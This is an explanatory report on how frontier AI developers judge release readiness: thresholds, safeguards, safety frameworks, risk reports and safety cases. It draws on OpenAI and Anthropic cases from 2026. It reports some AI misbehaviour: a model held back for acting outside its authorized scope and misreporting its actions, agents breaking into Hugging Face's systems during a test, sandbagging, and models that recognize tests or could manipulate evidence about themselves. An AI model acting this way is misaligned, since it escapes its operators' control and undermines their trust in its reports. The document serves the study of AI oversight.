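# Criteria for judging whether a frontier AI model is ready for deployment

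## What a release decision is and which questions it asks

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies build such models. Before a company releases a new one, a group inside the company decides whether it is ready, sometimes using results from outside testers. By then the model has been built and usually has a launch date. The group can approve the release, delay it or reject it.

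OpenAI gave all three answers within a month in 2026. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026), dated September 1, explains that the company had delayed parts of the development and release of its model GPT-6 Astra for several weeks while it strengthened the model's protections, and that it now considered them good enough. It released the model two days later. On September 28 it held back the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which shows that a later version is not always more ready for release. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that this version "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior. The model was due in ChatGPT and in the coding tool Codex the following month. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More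 Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, it had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorized scope and how it reported the actions it had taken.

### Criteria, thresholds and safeguards

A criterion is a question whose answer counts for or against releasing a model, such as whether the model could break into well-defended computer systems. To act on the answer, a developer needs a threshold, which is a level of capability or risk set in advance that triggers required safeguards or stops a release. A model reaches OpenAI's highest cybersecurity threshold, called Critical, if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them with no human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only the goal. GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI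 placed at this level.

Developers write their thresholds into a safety framework, a published document that also says what they must do when a model reaches a threshold. METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, counted twelve companies with such a framework in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of them had set capability thresholds.

OpenAI released Astra although the model had reached the top threshold, because the company judged its safeguards sufficient. A safeguard is any measure that lowers risk, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its use, monitoring it or limiting who has access. OpenAI used all four. Its monitors can stop unauthorized activity, and it at first limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's set of cybersecurity "jailbreaks"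 (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That leaves about one request in twelve for the filters and monitors to catch.

Elicitation means using prompts, tools and training to get the best performance a model can give on a test. Without enough of it, a dangerous model can look harmless. The cybersecurity scores OpenAI published for Astra therefore come from the access level meant for approved defenders, not the default configuration most customers get. Similarly, Anthropic runs some of its tests on a "helpful only" version of a model, which has no safeguards. Only seven of the twelve policies METR compared included a commitment to this kind of testing.

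The developer publishes the test results with the model in a report called a system card, which also describes the model's safeguards. These reports have grown long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview runs to more than 240 pages. The company that writes the card also wants to release the model, so readers see the case as the developer chose to present it.

### Forms of release

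Release, or deployment, means making a model available to the developer's own staff, to vetted partners, to the general public under safeguards, or to anyone who downloads it. These kinds of release differ in who can use the model and what the developer can still do if something goes wrong.

Developers usually release a model to their own staff first. Outsiders cannot yet misuse it, so the main worry is what the model itself might do with access to the company's systems. Before opening an early version of Mythos Preview to widespread internal use on February 24, 2026, Anthropic held a 24-hour review of the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. The company had not done this before and wanted some assurance that the model would not damage internal infrastructure. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists a similar check for Astra, an alignment evaluation that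 can block internal use.

Staff may also use a new model to build the next one, and Anthropic now treats that as a separate decision. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company is introducing a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future models. The delay in that headline concerns pretraining, the first large stage of training. It does not affect the availability of current models, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Training and release are separate decisions, so a company can slow its training while still selling current models, or keep a finished model in-house.

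Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026, but only to partners. In tests, the model had found and exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human guidance. Because of this one capability, Anthropic offered the model to organizations that maintain important software and restricted its use to cybersecurity, so that defenders would have it first. The company had concluded under its own safety framework that catastrophic risks remained low, and it noted in a footnote that the framework did not require the restriction.

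General access followed in June, when Anthropic released its next model of this class in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had additional safeguards that blocked tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it. Anthropic states that both are the same underlying model. The company kept this arrangement in September for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, according to their *System Card* (2026). Asking whether a model is ready is therefore incomplete without specifying who will use it and with which safeguards. OpenAI also staggered Astra's launch. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organizations got it first, with paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers to follow within days.

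All these users send their requests to computers that the developer controls or supervises, so access can end. Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ended on June 12, 2026, after a US government export-control directive, according to *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a page about the system card by the software vendor Bike4Mind. Anthropic later restored access to Fable 5, according to its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*.

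A developer cannot reverse the release of downloadable weights, the numbers a model acquires in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot monitor it or cut off access. Refusals also offer less protection, because the holder can train the model further. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that further training can modify a model's behavior but that its fundamental capabilities "remain latent", in a passage reproduced in the OpenAI community forum post *GPT-4 System Card by OpenAI*. Showing that filters and monitoring make a hosted model safe is therefore very little evidence that the same model is safe as a download. The relevant test for a downloadable model is what it can do after someone has tried to remove its safeguards.

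### The GPT-4 list of 2023

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* of March 2023 already contained most of the questions that developers now ask about a new model. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision before launching it. OpenAI named twelve risks in the card but noted that the categories overlap and that the card was not comprehensive.

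| Risk | What it covered | Main evidence OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | False or unsupported statements | Scores 19 and 29 percentage points better than GPT-3.5 on two internal tests |
| Harmful content | Hate speech, self-harm advice, help in planning violence | Automated tests: 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer requests for disallowed content |
| Harms of representation, allocation and quality of service | Stereotypes, unfair decisions, worse performance for some groups | Examples from testers |
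| Disinformation and influence operations | Misleading content made to order | Testers' trials, plus research on GPT-3 |
| Weapons | Information useful for nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons | Testers' comparison with search engines |
| Privacy | Identifying people by combining pieces of data | Examples, such as linking an email address to a phone number |
| Cybersecurity | Finding and exploiting software flaws, deceiving people into giving access | Trials by outside security experts |
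| Risky emergent behaviors | Long-term planning, gaining resources, self-replication | Preliminary trials by the Alignment Research Center |
| Interactions with other systems | Dangers that arise when the model has tools, or when many institutions rely on it | One tester's experiment with chemistry tools |
| Economic impacts | Lost jobs, lower pay, greater inequality | Earlier research and expectations |
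| Acceleration | Racing between developers and falling safety standards | Forecasters' predictions |
| Overreliance | Excessive trust in the model | Argument and some early studies |

OpenAI grouped very different problems under the heading of safety challenges. A false statement is a property of one answer, while a race between companies or a fall in wages depends on what thousands of other people do.

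The evidence was just as mixed. The largest part came from red teaming, in which people look for a system's flaws as an attacker would. OpenAI engaged more than 50 outside experts from fields including chemistry, nuclear risk, law, education and economics. It acknowledged that most had ties to English-speaking, Western countries, and that its way of finding them probably favored risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind. Such experts are good at showing that a failure is possible, but they cannot determine how often it will happen. OpenAI also warned that it had hand-picked the examples it published.

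OpenAI built automated tests to measure frequencies, mainly of content that broke its own rules, and used them to compare successive versions of the model. The most useful part of the card is probably the comparison of an early GPT-4, which had minimal safeguards, with the version OpenAI launched, because it gives some idea of how much difference the safeguards made. But most of the numbers are in the first two rows of the table, and the lower rows contain mostly description.

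The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, tested earlier versions of GPT-4, not the one OpenAI released. It found them ineffective at copying themselves to new servers and acquiring resources, but it could not train them further for the task. OpenAI wrote that the final version had improved in relevant ways and that a reliable judgment would need more experiments.

OpenAI also attached no threshold to any of the twelve risks. It described the launch as a balance between limiting risk, enabling good uses and learning from deployment, but the card doesn't specify what result would have stopped it. Companies later set thresholds for only some of these risks. In METR's comparison of twelve company policies, the most commonly covered threats were biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. METR didn't list job losses or overreliance as threats covered by any of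 the policies.

### Capability, risk and harm

Discussions of these lists often confuse what a model can do (its capabilities), what might go wrong (risks) and what has gone wrong (harms). If a car can reach 240 kilometers an hour, that is a capability, which testers can establish in an afternoon on an empty track. The risk is how likely a crash is and how bad it would be. It depends on who buys the car, where they drive, whether the maker fits a speed limiter and how easily an owner can remove it, so an insurer has to estimate it from data about drivers and roads. A harm is a crash that has happened. Police and hospital records provide evidence of the crash, but someone still has to work out whether it was caused by speed or ice on the road.

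The weapons tests on GPT-4 measured what the model could do in a controlled setting. Red teamers researched a set of questions with GPT-4 and with ordinary search engines, and found that the model shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without loss of accuracy. This is a measure of uplift, which is how much better or faster people do a task with the model than without it. OpenAI added that the team had not tried to assess how likely anyone was to use the model for this purpose, and that a weapon also requires materials and laboratory equipment. Working out the risk from the hours saved would require estimating how many people want such a weapon, what else stands in their way, and whether the safeguards would hold. It would also require judging marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what is already possible with existing models and tools.

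The absence of a rare catastrophe in the year after a launch is also weak evidence that it was unlikely, just as one fast driver's year without a crash is weak evidence that driving fast is safe.

Some harms appear early enough to inform a release decision. In 2026, OpenAI agents running a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and designed a new test based on the incident, to see whether a model given a very hard task would attack the surrounding systems instead. The company could use the result when it decided on Astra. Job losses and misplaced trust rarely appear this early because they build up across many workplaces and conversations after a model is released. This is one reason OpenAI had so little to put in those rows in 2023.

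## How test results are turned into a decision to release

A company needs more than a test score to decide whether to release a model. If a model answers 80% of the questions in a test of laboratory skills, someone still has to decide whether that makes it dangerous, whether the safeguards are strong enough, and whether to accept the danger that remains. Risk managers in other fields take such questions in a standard order. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes five stages: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. During planning, an organization decides how it will judge whether a risk is acceptable. It does this before it has any results because, if it waited for the score, it could find a reason to set the limit just above it.

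### From a list of risks to a signature

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers every step from test results to a release decision, so it is a useful example. It applies only to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that does economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI fully tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). It studies five more without setting thresholds for them, including sandbagging, in which a model performs differently on a test than in real use.

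OpenAI sets two thresholds for each tracked category. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent. In biology, a model is High if it gives people with basic technical training meaningfully more help in making a known biological or chemical threat than the tools of 2021 did. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

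Before release, OpenAI runs a set of automated tests on every covered model. For each test, it has chosen in advance a score that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best tools available, but still treats the result as a lower bound because people may later find better ways to prompt the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet European and Californian rules, notes that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold but cannot establish that it has. For example, a model might know every fact in a test about pathogens and still be of little use to a beginner in a laboratory. OpenAI can therefore follow up with slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or trials by outside experts.

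The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The panel can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or it can ask for a deep dive.

If the model has crossed a capability threshold, OpenAI next lists the plausible ways the planned release could lead to severe harm. For each one, it picks a safeguard, a way to measure how well the safeguard works, and the result the safeguard must achieve. OpenAI previously reran the capability tests on the model with its safeguards switched on, an approach it now calls flawed. A low score on such a rerun mostly shows that the model refused those particular prompts, and an attacker will write different ones.

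A Safeguards Report sets out this evidence and estimates the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. The panel can then recommend release, request more evidence, or propose changes such as stronger safeguards or different release conditions. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk.

OpenAI documents the panel's decision and reasoning, and for major releases it publishes the reasoning and test results, sometimes with redactions. OpenAI's 2026 rules also require it to write down the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. It decides at least every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models. This is useful because later changes, such as a new jailbreak, can invalidate a justification that was sound at launch.

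### Who signs

At OpenAI, the chief executive decides whether to release a model, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms. Leadership can also make decisions without the group, and under the framework, the group cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the chief executive's decisions, and the board can reverse them. For releases in the European Union, the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary also oversee the risks.

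The panel also depends on the employees who run the tests and write the reports. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) says the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists.

Under the 2025 versions of Anthropic's policy, its Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive decided together whether to release a model. Since April 2026, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management that elects most of the board, has had the power to request an external review of the company's risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewers. This power does not let it veto a release. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework assigned the release decision to corporate governance bodies and did not name an executive who must sign.

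Few AI companies have given one senior person the job of challenging a launch. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the frameworks of twelve companies and found that only Anthropic's described a dedicated executive risk officer in detail. Banks and nuclear operators use roles like this so that whoever judges the risk has not also promised a launch date.

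### What triggers action at each company

At OpenAI, reaching a capability threshold triggers a requirement. A model that reaches High in biology or cybersecurity needs safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use it. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI's 2025 framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI added that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

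GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach that point. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised to "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* describes this as a rewrite of the company's main security document.

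Searches in early December 2026 turned up no rewritten version. On September 28, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework" for its new practices, and in November it described its safeguards at each stage in a web article, *Managing frontier AI risk*. The April 2025 version therefore appears to be the one in force, and OpenAI seems to have released a Critical model before making the update it had expected to make first. By then, OpenAI had paused part of its training and published a description of the new safeguards. But it wrote the Critical standard when it already had a Critical model, which setting a threshold in advance is supposed to prevent.

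Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework set them for weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation. A model that reached one could go on general release only after a governance body had judged the company's safety case adequate.

Companies can define similarly named thresholds differently. OpenAI compares a beginner using the model with a beginner using the tools of 2021. For new biological and chemical weapons, the test in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is whether a well-funded team could use the model to do what would require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists if only the best AI models of 2023 were available. The same model could cross one company's threshold and stay below the other's, so readers need the definition to understand what "below the threshold" means.

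### Anthropic's move to risk reports

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In early versions of the framework, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. If a model reached a given capability, the company had to have the matching protections in place.

Version 3.0, of February 2026, ended that arrangement. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8 and was still current on December 2 (Anthropic, 2026). For each threshold, it lists what Anthropic plans to do as a company, such as keeping up the filters and access controls it already uses against weapons misuse, and what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic states that it cannot commit to taking the industry-wide measures on its own, mainly because one cautious company cannot control the total risk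 if others carry on. It also admits that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests would show that a model has crossed a threshold.

Anthropic now sets out much of the reasoning behind its release decisions in Risk Reports. It describes what its models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe and what its safeguards achieve, then gives an overall level of risk and explains whether it believes the benefits justify that risk. A report can cover several models, including ones Anthropic has not released.

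The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) illustrates how test results inform a release decision. Its argument has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that expected harm from known misalignment is low. Another is that severe misalignment that is both unknown and present in all of a model's behavior is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support that claim: experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the way Anthropic trained the current models, and its alignment tests. Each line alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them to reach "very unlikely" makes sense if they can fail independently, but less so if one problem could undermine several of them. The report lists such a problem among its limitations, which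 is that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

Observers disagreed about the change. GovAI, a research organization, thought it better on balance to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow in practice, but added that the result depends on how Anthropic implements the policy and how other companies react. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic had broken promises that many people had relied on in important decisions, and that the new policy was built on flexibility. Both points can be true, since a Risk Report gives outsiders more to read than a yes-or-no threshold did, but they can no longer predict from the policy what result would stop a release.

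Anthropic's six-week delay of November 2026 shows how much release decisions now depend on judgment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes it as a pause in the general release of new advanced models, though other accounts place the delay in pretraining. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei said he could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", but no published score determines when the company will be satisfied.

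### Five tests for a tracked risk

None of these thresholds covers lost jobs or misplaced trust. OpenAI is the company that has explained most clearly how it chooses, and its explanation accounts for most of the gap. OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates passes five tests:

1. Plausible: it is possible to identify a causal pathway from the capability to a severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
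3. Severe: there is a plausible way for the harm to reach the scale in OpenAI's definition.
4. Net new: people could not bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

OpenAI does not apply these tests to economic displacement in the framework, but it isn't hard to do. There is a causal path if an employer hires fewer people for a task because the model does it. The scale could also be large enough. If five million people lost jobs that paid $60,000 a year, they would lose $300 billion in annual pay. But employers and customers would gain some of that money, and OpenAI doesn't specify whether lost wages count as economic damage.

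Measuring displacement is harder. A developer can test whether a model does an accountant's tasks, but how many accountants then lose their jobs depends on prices, regulation, demand for accounting and how quickly firms reorganize. Tests of the model don't measure these. Displacement is not clearly novel, since machines were replacing workers long before 2021, although the speed and cost might be new. It most clearly fails the fifth test, because job losses build up over months or years and governments have remedies such as unemployment insurance and retraining, even if these often work badly.

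Overreliance meets the criteria less well. It could cause severe harm if, for example, thousands of doctors accepted the same wrong advice about a drug. But the danger depends as much on the doctors as on the model, so it is difficult to measure with a capability test. The risk is also not new, since people trusted search results and navigation systems too much before 2021. Most individual mistakes are discovered one at a time and can be corrected.

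A close precedent is persuasion, which OpenAI stopped tracking in 2025. OpenAI said that many of the problems need society-wide solutions and that the risks did not meet its definition of severe harm. It still bans the use of its products to manipulate political views, but it no longer has a threshold for persuasion skill that could hold up a release. This exclusion is not inevitable, since Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in the same year.

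The fifth test has a sensible basis, because a company can respond to a slow harm after release, whereas delaying the launch may be the only chance to prevent a fast or permanent one. But this assumes that someone will watch for the slow harm and have the power to respond. OpenAI also applies the tests with some flexibility. It tracks AI self-improvement because a rapid acceleration could be "potentially irremediable", while conceding that the resulting harm is hard to predict. One could make a similar argument about a sudden collapse in demand for office work.

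The 2026 rules leave the same gap. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a much lower bar, which includes risks that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But those losses have to come from a single incident, which excludes unemployment.

### Which criteria can block a release

The table is based on the two companies' written frameworks. A system card can still report results on a subject that the framework omits, as the GPT-4 card did with economic impacts and overreliance.

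| Criterion | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Can block | Threshold that triggers planned safeguards |
| Cyberattacks | Can block | No threshold of its own |
| Faster AI research | Critical level halts development; High level requires only security controls | Threshold that triggers planned safeguards and reporting |
| Acting outside instructions | Can block a model that has reached High or Critical in a tracked category | Reported in Risk Reports, with an overall level of risk |
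| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Studied, no threshold | No threshold |
| Manipulation of public opinion | Named as a risk, approach "exploratory" | Absent |
| Rivals' releases | Can lower the safeguards required | Some commitments depend on them |
| Economic displacement | Absent | Absent |
| Overreliance | Absent | Absent |
| Sycophancy and emotional dependence | Absent; OpenAI studies emotional well-being separately | Absent |

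"Can block" in OpenAI's column means that the company must have adequate safeguards before it goes ahead, and OpenAI itself judges whether they are adequate. When a model crosses a threshold at Anthropic, the company applies safeguards and publishes a judgment, but the crossing does not trigger an automatic stop, except under some commitments that depend on what competitors do.

Companies sometimes apply stricter criteria than the written ones in the table. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its cyber capabilities, although its policy did not require this. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behavior, an area where OpenAI's thresholds are still "exploratory" except for AI self-improvement. Outsiders cannot rely on such decisions, because a company can drop a criterion it adopted voluntarily.

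### How much risk is acceptable

Some risk always remains after the tests and safeguards, and somebody has to accept it. British safety law requires employers to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". A court explained in 1949 that an employer may stop adding precautions only when the money, time or trouble needed for another one would far outweigh the reduction in risk. The British safety regulator applies this rule mainly to risks between two limits. It treats a yearly chance of death above about 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for almost any group of workers, and a chance below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

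AI developers have borrowed some of the British rule's language but not its numbers. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and asks its advisory panel to make its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. Like the British rule, this weighs safety against burden, but OpenAI sets no upper limit on risk and no ratio between the two. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models during training and testing uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. To determine whether doubling the monitoring would be reasonable, the company would need to know how much risk the extra monitoring would remove, and it has published no such figure.

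The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, takes a different approach to the uncertainty. Developers can voluntarily sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories have to define in advance which risks they will accept and include a safety margin, much as a crane that breaks at ten tons is labeled for a much lower weight. The margin allows for tests that missed a capability, capabilities that improve after the assessment, and safeguards that turn out weaker than expected.

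OpenAI has treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It did so with Astra in August 2026, more than three weeks before it reached a firm conclusion. This is a reasonable way to handle doubt about a capability, but it doesn't address doubt about the safeguards, where an error would be at least as serious. OpenAI also gives no figure for an "appropriate" margin.

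#### Adding up unlike risks

OpenAI judges each category separately, and one bad result is enough to stop a release. This rule is simple and prevents a good score in biology from making up for a bad one in cybersecurity. However, a model can pass every category by a narrow margin. If it had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in each of three independent areas, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be almost 3%. A company that found 1% just acceptable might not accept 3%, but the procedure has no step for calculating the combined risk. Risk also adds up across models when a company releases several a year and assesses them one by one.

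Adding the risks together would require a common unit, which is hard to derive from the published definitions. OpenAI's 2026 rules set thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion of damage, which works out at $20 million per death. Its *Preparedness Framework* sets them at thousands of deaths or grave injuries and hundreds of billions of dollars, or around $100 million per person. These ratios differ by a factor of five, though OpenAI surely didn't intend either as a conversion rate, since the deaths and dollar amounts are separate triggers.

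Harms such as job losses and false beliefs are even harder to weigh against a model's benefits, because people disagree about how bad they are and because the people harmed are not the people who benefit. Anthropic's Risk Reports weigh all the risks they cover against the benefits, but in words rather than numbers, so readers can follow the argument but have no calculation to check.

#### Safety cases

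If there is no agreed numerical threshold, a developer can instead present a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is safe enough to release in a particular setting. Stelling and colleagues distinguish three kinds of argument that safety cases for frontier models usually rely on. The developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a given harm, that safeguards would prevent it from doing so, or that it is unlikely to try.

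Arguments from inability are the easiest to support, but they stop applying as models become more capable. For a model like Astra, which OpenAI considers capable of attacking well-defended systems, only the other two kinds of argument are available. Both depend on predicting how people and models will behave in untested situations.

The main advantage of a safety case is that the developer has to explain how its evidence supports its conclusion, so a critic can point to the step that fails. A system card may contain 200 pages of results without explaining why they mean the model is safe enough to release.

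OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that earlier models did not have. Aircraft engineers have decades of data on metal fatigue, but a developer's experience with last year's model may not apply to this year's. Anthropic, whose policy relies on "strong arguments" for safety, accepts that companies may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. It also warns that highly capable models could manipulate the evidence about themselves, especially if they do much of the research behind the assessment. Its August report includes a review, by its own model Claude, of the misalignment assessment. Claude may well spot mistakes, but its review can hardly count as independent.

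An older objection is that the people who write a safety case may set out to confirm that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although the fleet had a recently completed safety case. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that those responsible had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe and had missed the dangers that destroyed it. An AI developer preparing a launch has the same incentive to look for evidence that its product is safe. The remedy is for an independent reviewer with access to look for flaws in the argument, so the quality of outside review matters more under Anthropic's present policy than it did under fixed thresholds.

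### A score for twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at the research organization SaferAI tried to measure how much the frameworks commit companies to do. They drew 65 weighted criteria from established practices in high-risk industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyzes and treats risks, and how it governs that process. The researchers scored twelve companies on every criterion and gave a supporting quotation and a reason for each score.

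Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, which means much of the shortfall isn't due to unsolved science. The gap between best practice and the median was largest in governance, at 75% versus 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

Every company also scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most frameworks contained phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" at important points, including decisions to pause development. The law may encourage this vagueness, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, and a loosely worded framework is harder to violate.

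Anthropic's score of 34% doesn't mean that it was a third of the way to being safe. The researchers gave credit for commitments on paper, which a company may not follow, and they assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Scoring also involved subjective judgment. The benchmark came from a risk management framework whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also co-wrote the study, and someone who thinks nuclear power is a poor model for AI would choose different criteria. The study also predates version 3 of Anthropic's policy, so the highest score went to a policy that the company has since replaced.

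## Whether the model could help people cause mass harm

A developer first measures what the model can do with its safeguards off, then tests whether the safeguards keep that ability from people who would misuse it. The safeguard tests matter mainly for models capable of serious harm. They are especially important for the strongest models of late 2026, because OpenAI and Anthropic both treat their best models as able to help a person with basic training make a known biological weapon.

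In both parts, the evidence for safety is that testers tried and failed, either to get the model to do something dangerous or to break its safeguards. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard they tried.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring, are the cheapest evidence to collect. A low score helps rule out a danger if an attacker would need the skill being tested, but a high score proves much less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes four biology benchmarks, whose thresholds OpenAI based on human experts' scores.

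| What the benchmark covers | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Finding errors in published lab procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge that is rarely written down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column is included because Astra refused some of the questions, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered correctly. On the hands-on test, Astra scores well below the threshold if refusals count as wrong and well above it if they count as right. OpenAI used the higher figures, found three of the four scores above their thresholds, and classed Astra as High in biology as a precaution. It added that laboratory studies with human participants might change this conclusion.

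Experts can catch mistakes that a benchmark misses. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked specialists to plan catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 (no better than a textbook) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median score was 2, which meant that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemists compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. With so few experts, adding one more could change the results.

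The most direct evidence comes from an uplift trial, in which some people do a task with the model and others do it without. These trials are slow. Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use a harmless task that needs similar skills. Anthropic ran a similar exercise with five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using AI models. The teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure.

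This suggests that the model can make up for much of a missing specialty. Seven of the nine participants who gave a view thought the task would have been impossible without the model. But no team worked without it, so the exercise could not test that opinion or measure how much the model helped.

Red-teaming can find vulnerabilities in a model's safeguards, but it can't prove that there are none. If testers fail to get past the safeguards in 70 hours, an attacker with 700 hours may still succeed.

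### GPT-6 Astra, from warning to release

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent, including during training. A White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* said OpenAI voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release.

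The two-week training pause after the Hugging Face incident also covered some of Astra's training. OpenAI used the pause to isolate its training systems and expand monitoring. It held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted the main one on August 28. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1, when some smaller experiments were still on hold.

A Critical rating means a model can build attacks of every severity on unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only the goal.

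#### Testing what Astra could do

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark that measures how far a model gets toward a working attack on each of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. OpenAI gave full credit for a flaw if any one of five attempts produced a working attack, so a perfect score doesn't mean that Astra succeeded every time. Anthropic also reports single runs, and Mythos 5.1 produced a full attack in 222 of 410 (54%), a per-run success rate that isn't directly comparable with Astra's 100%.

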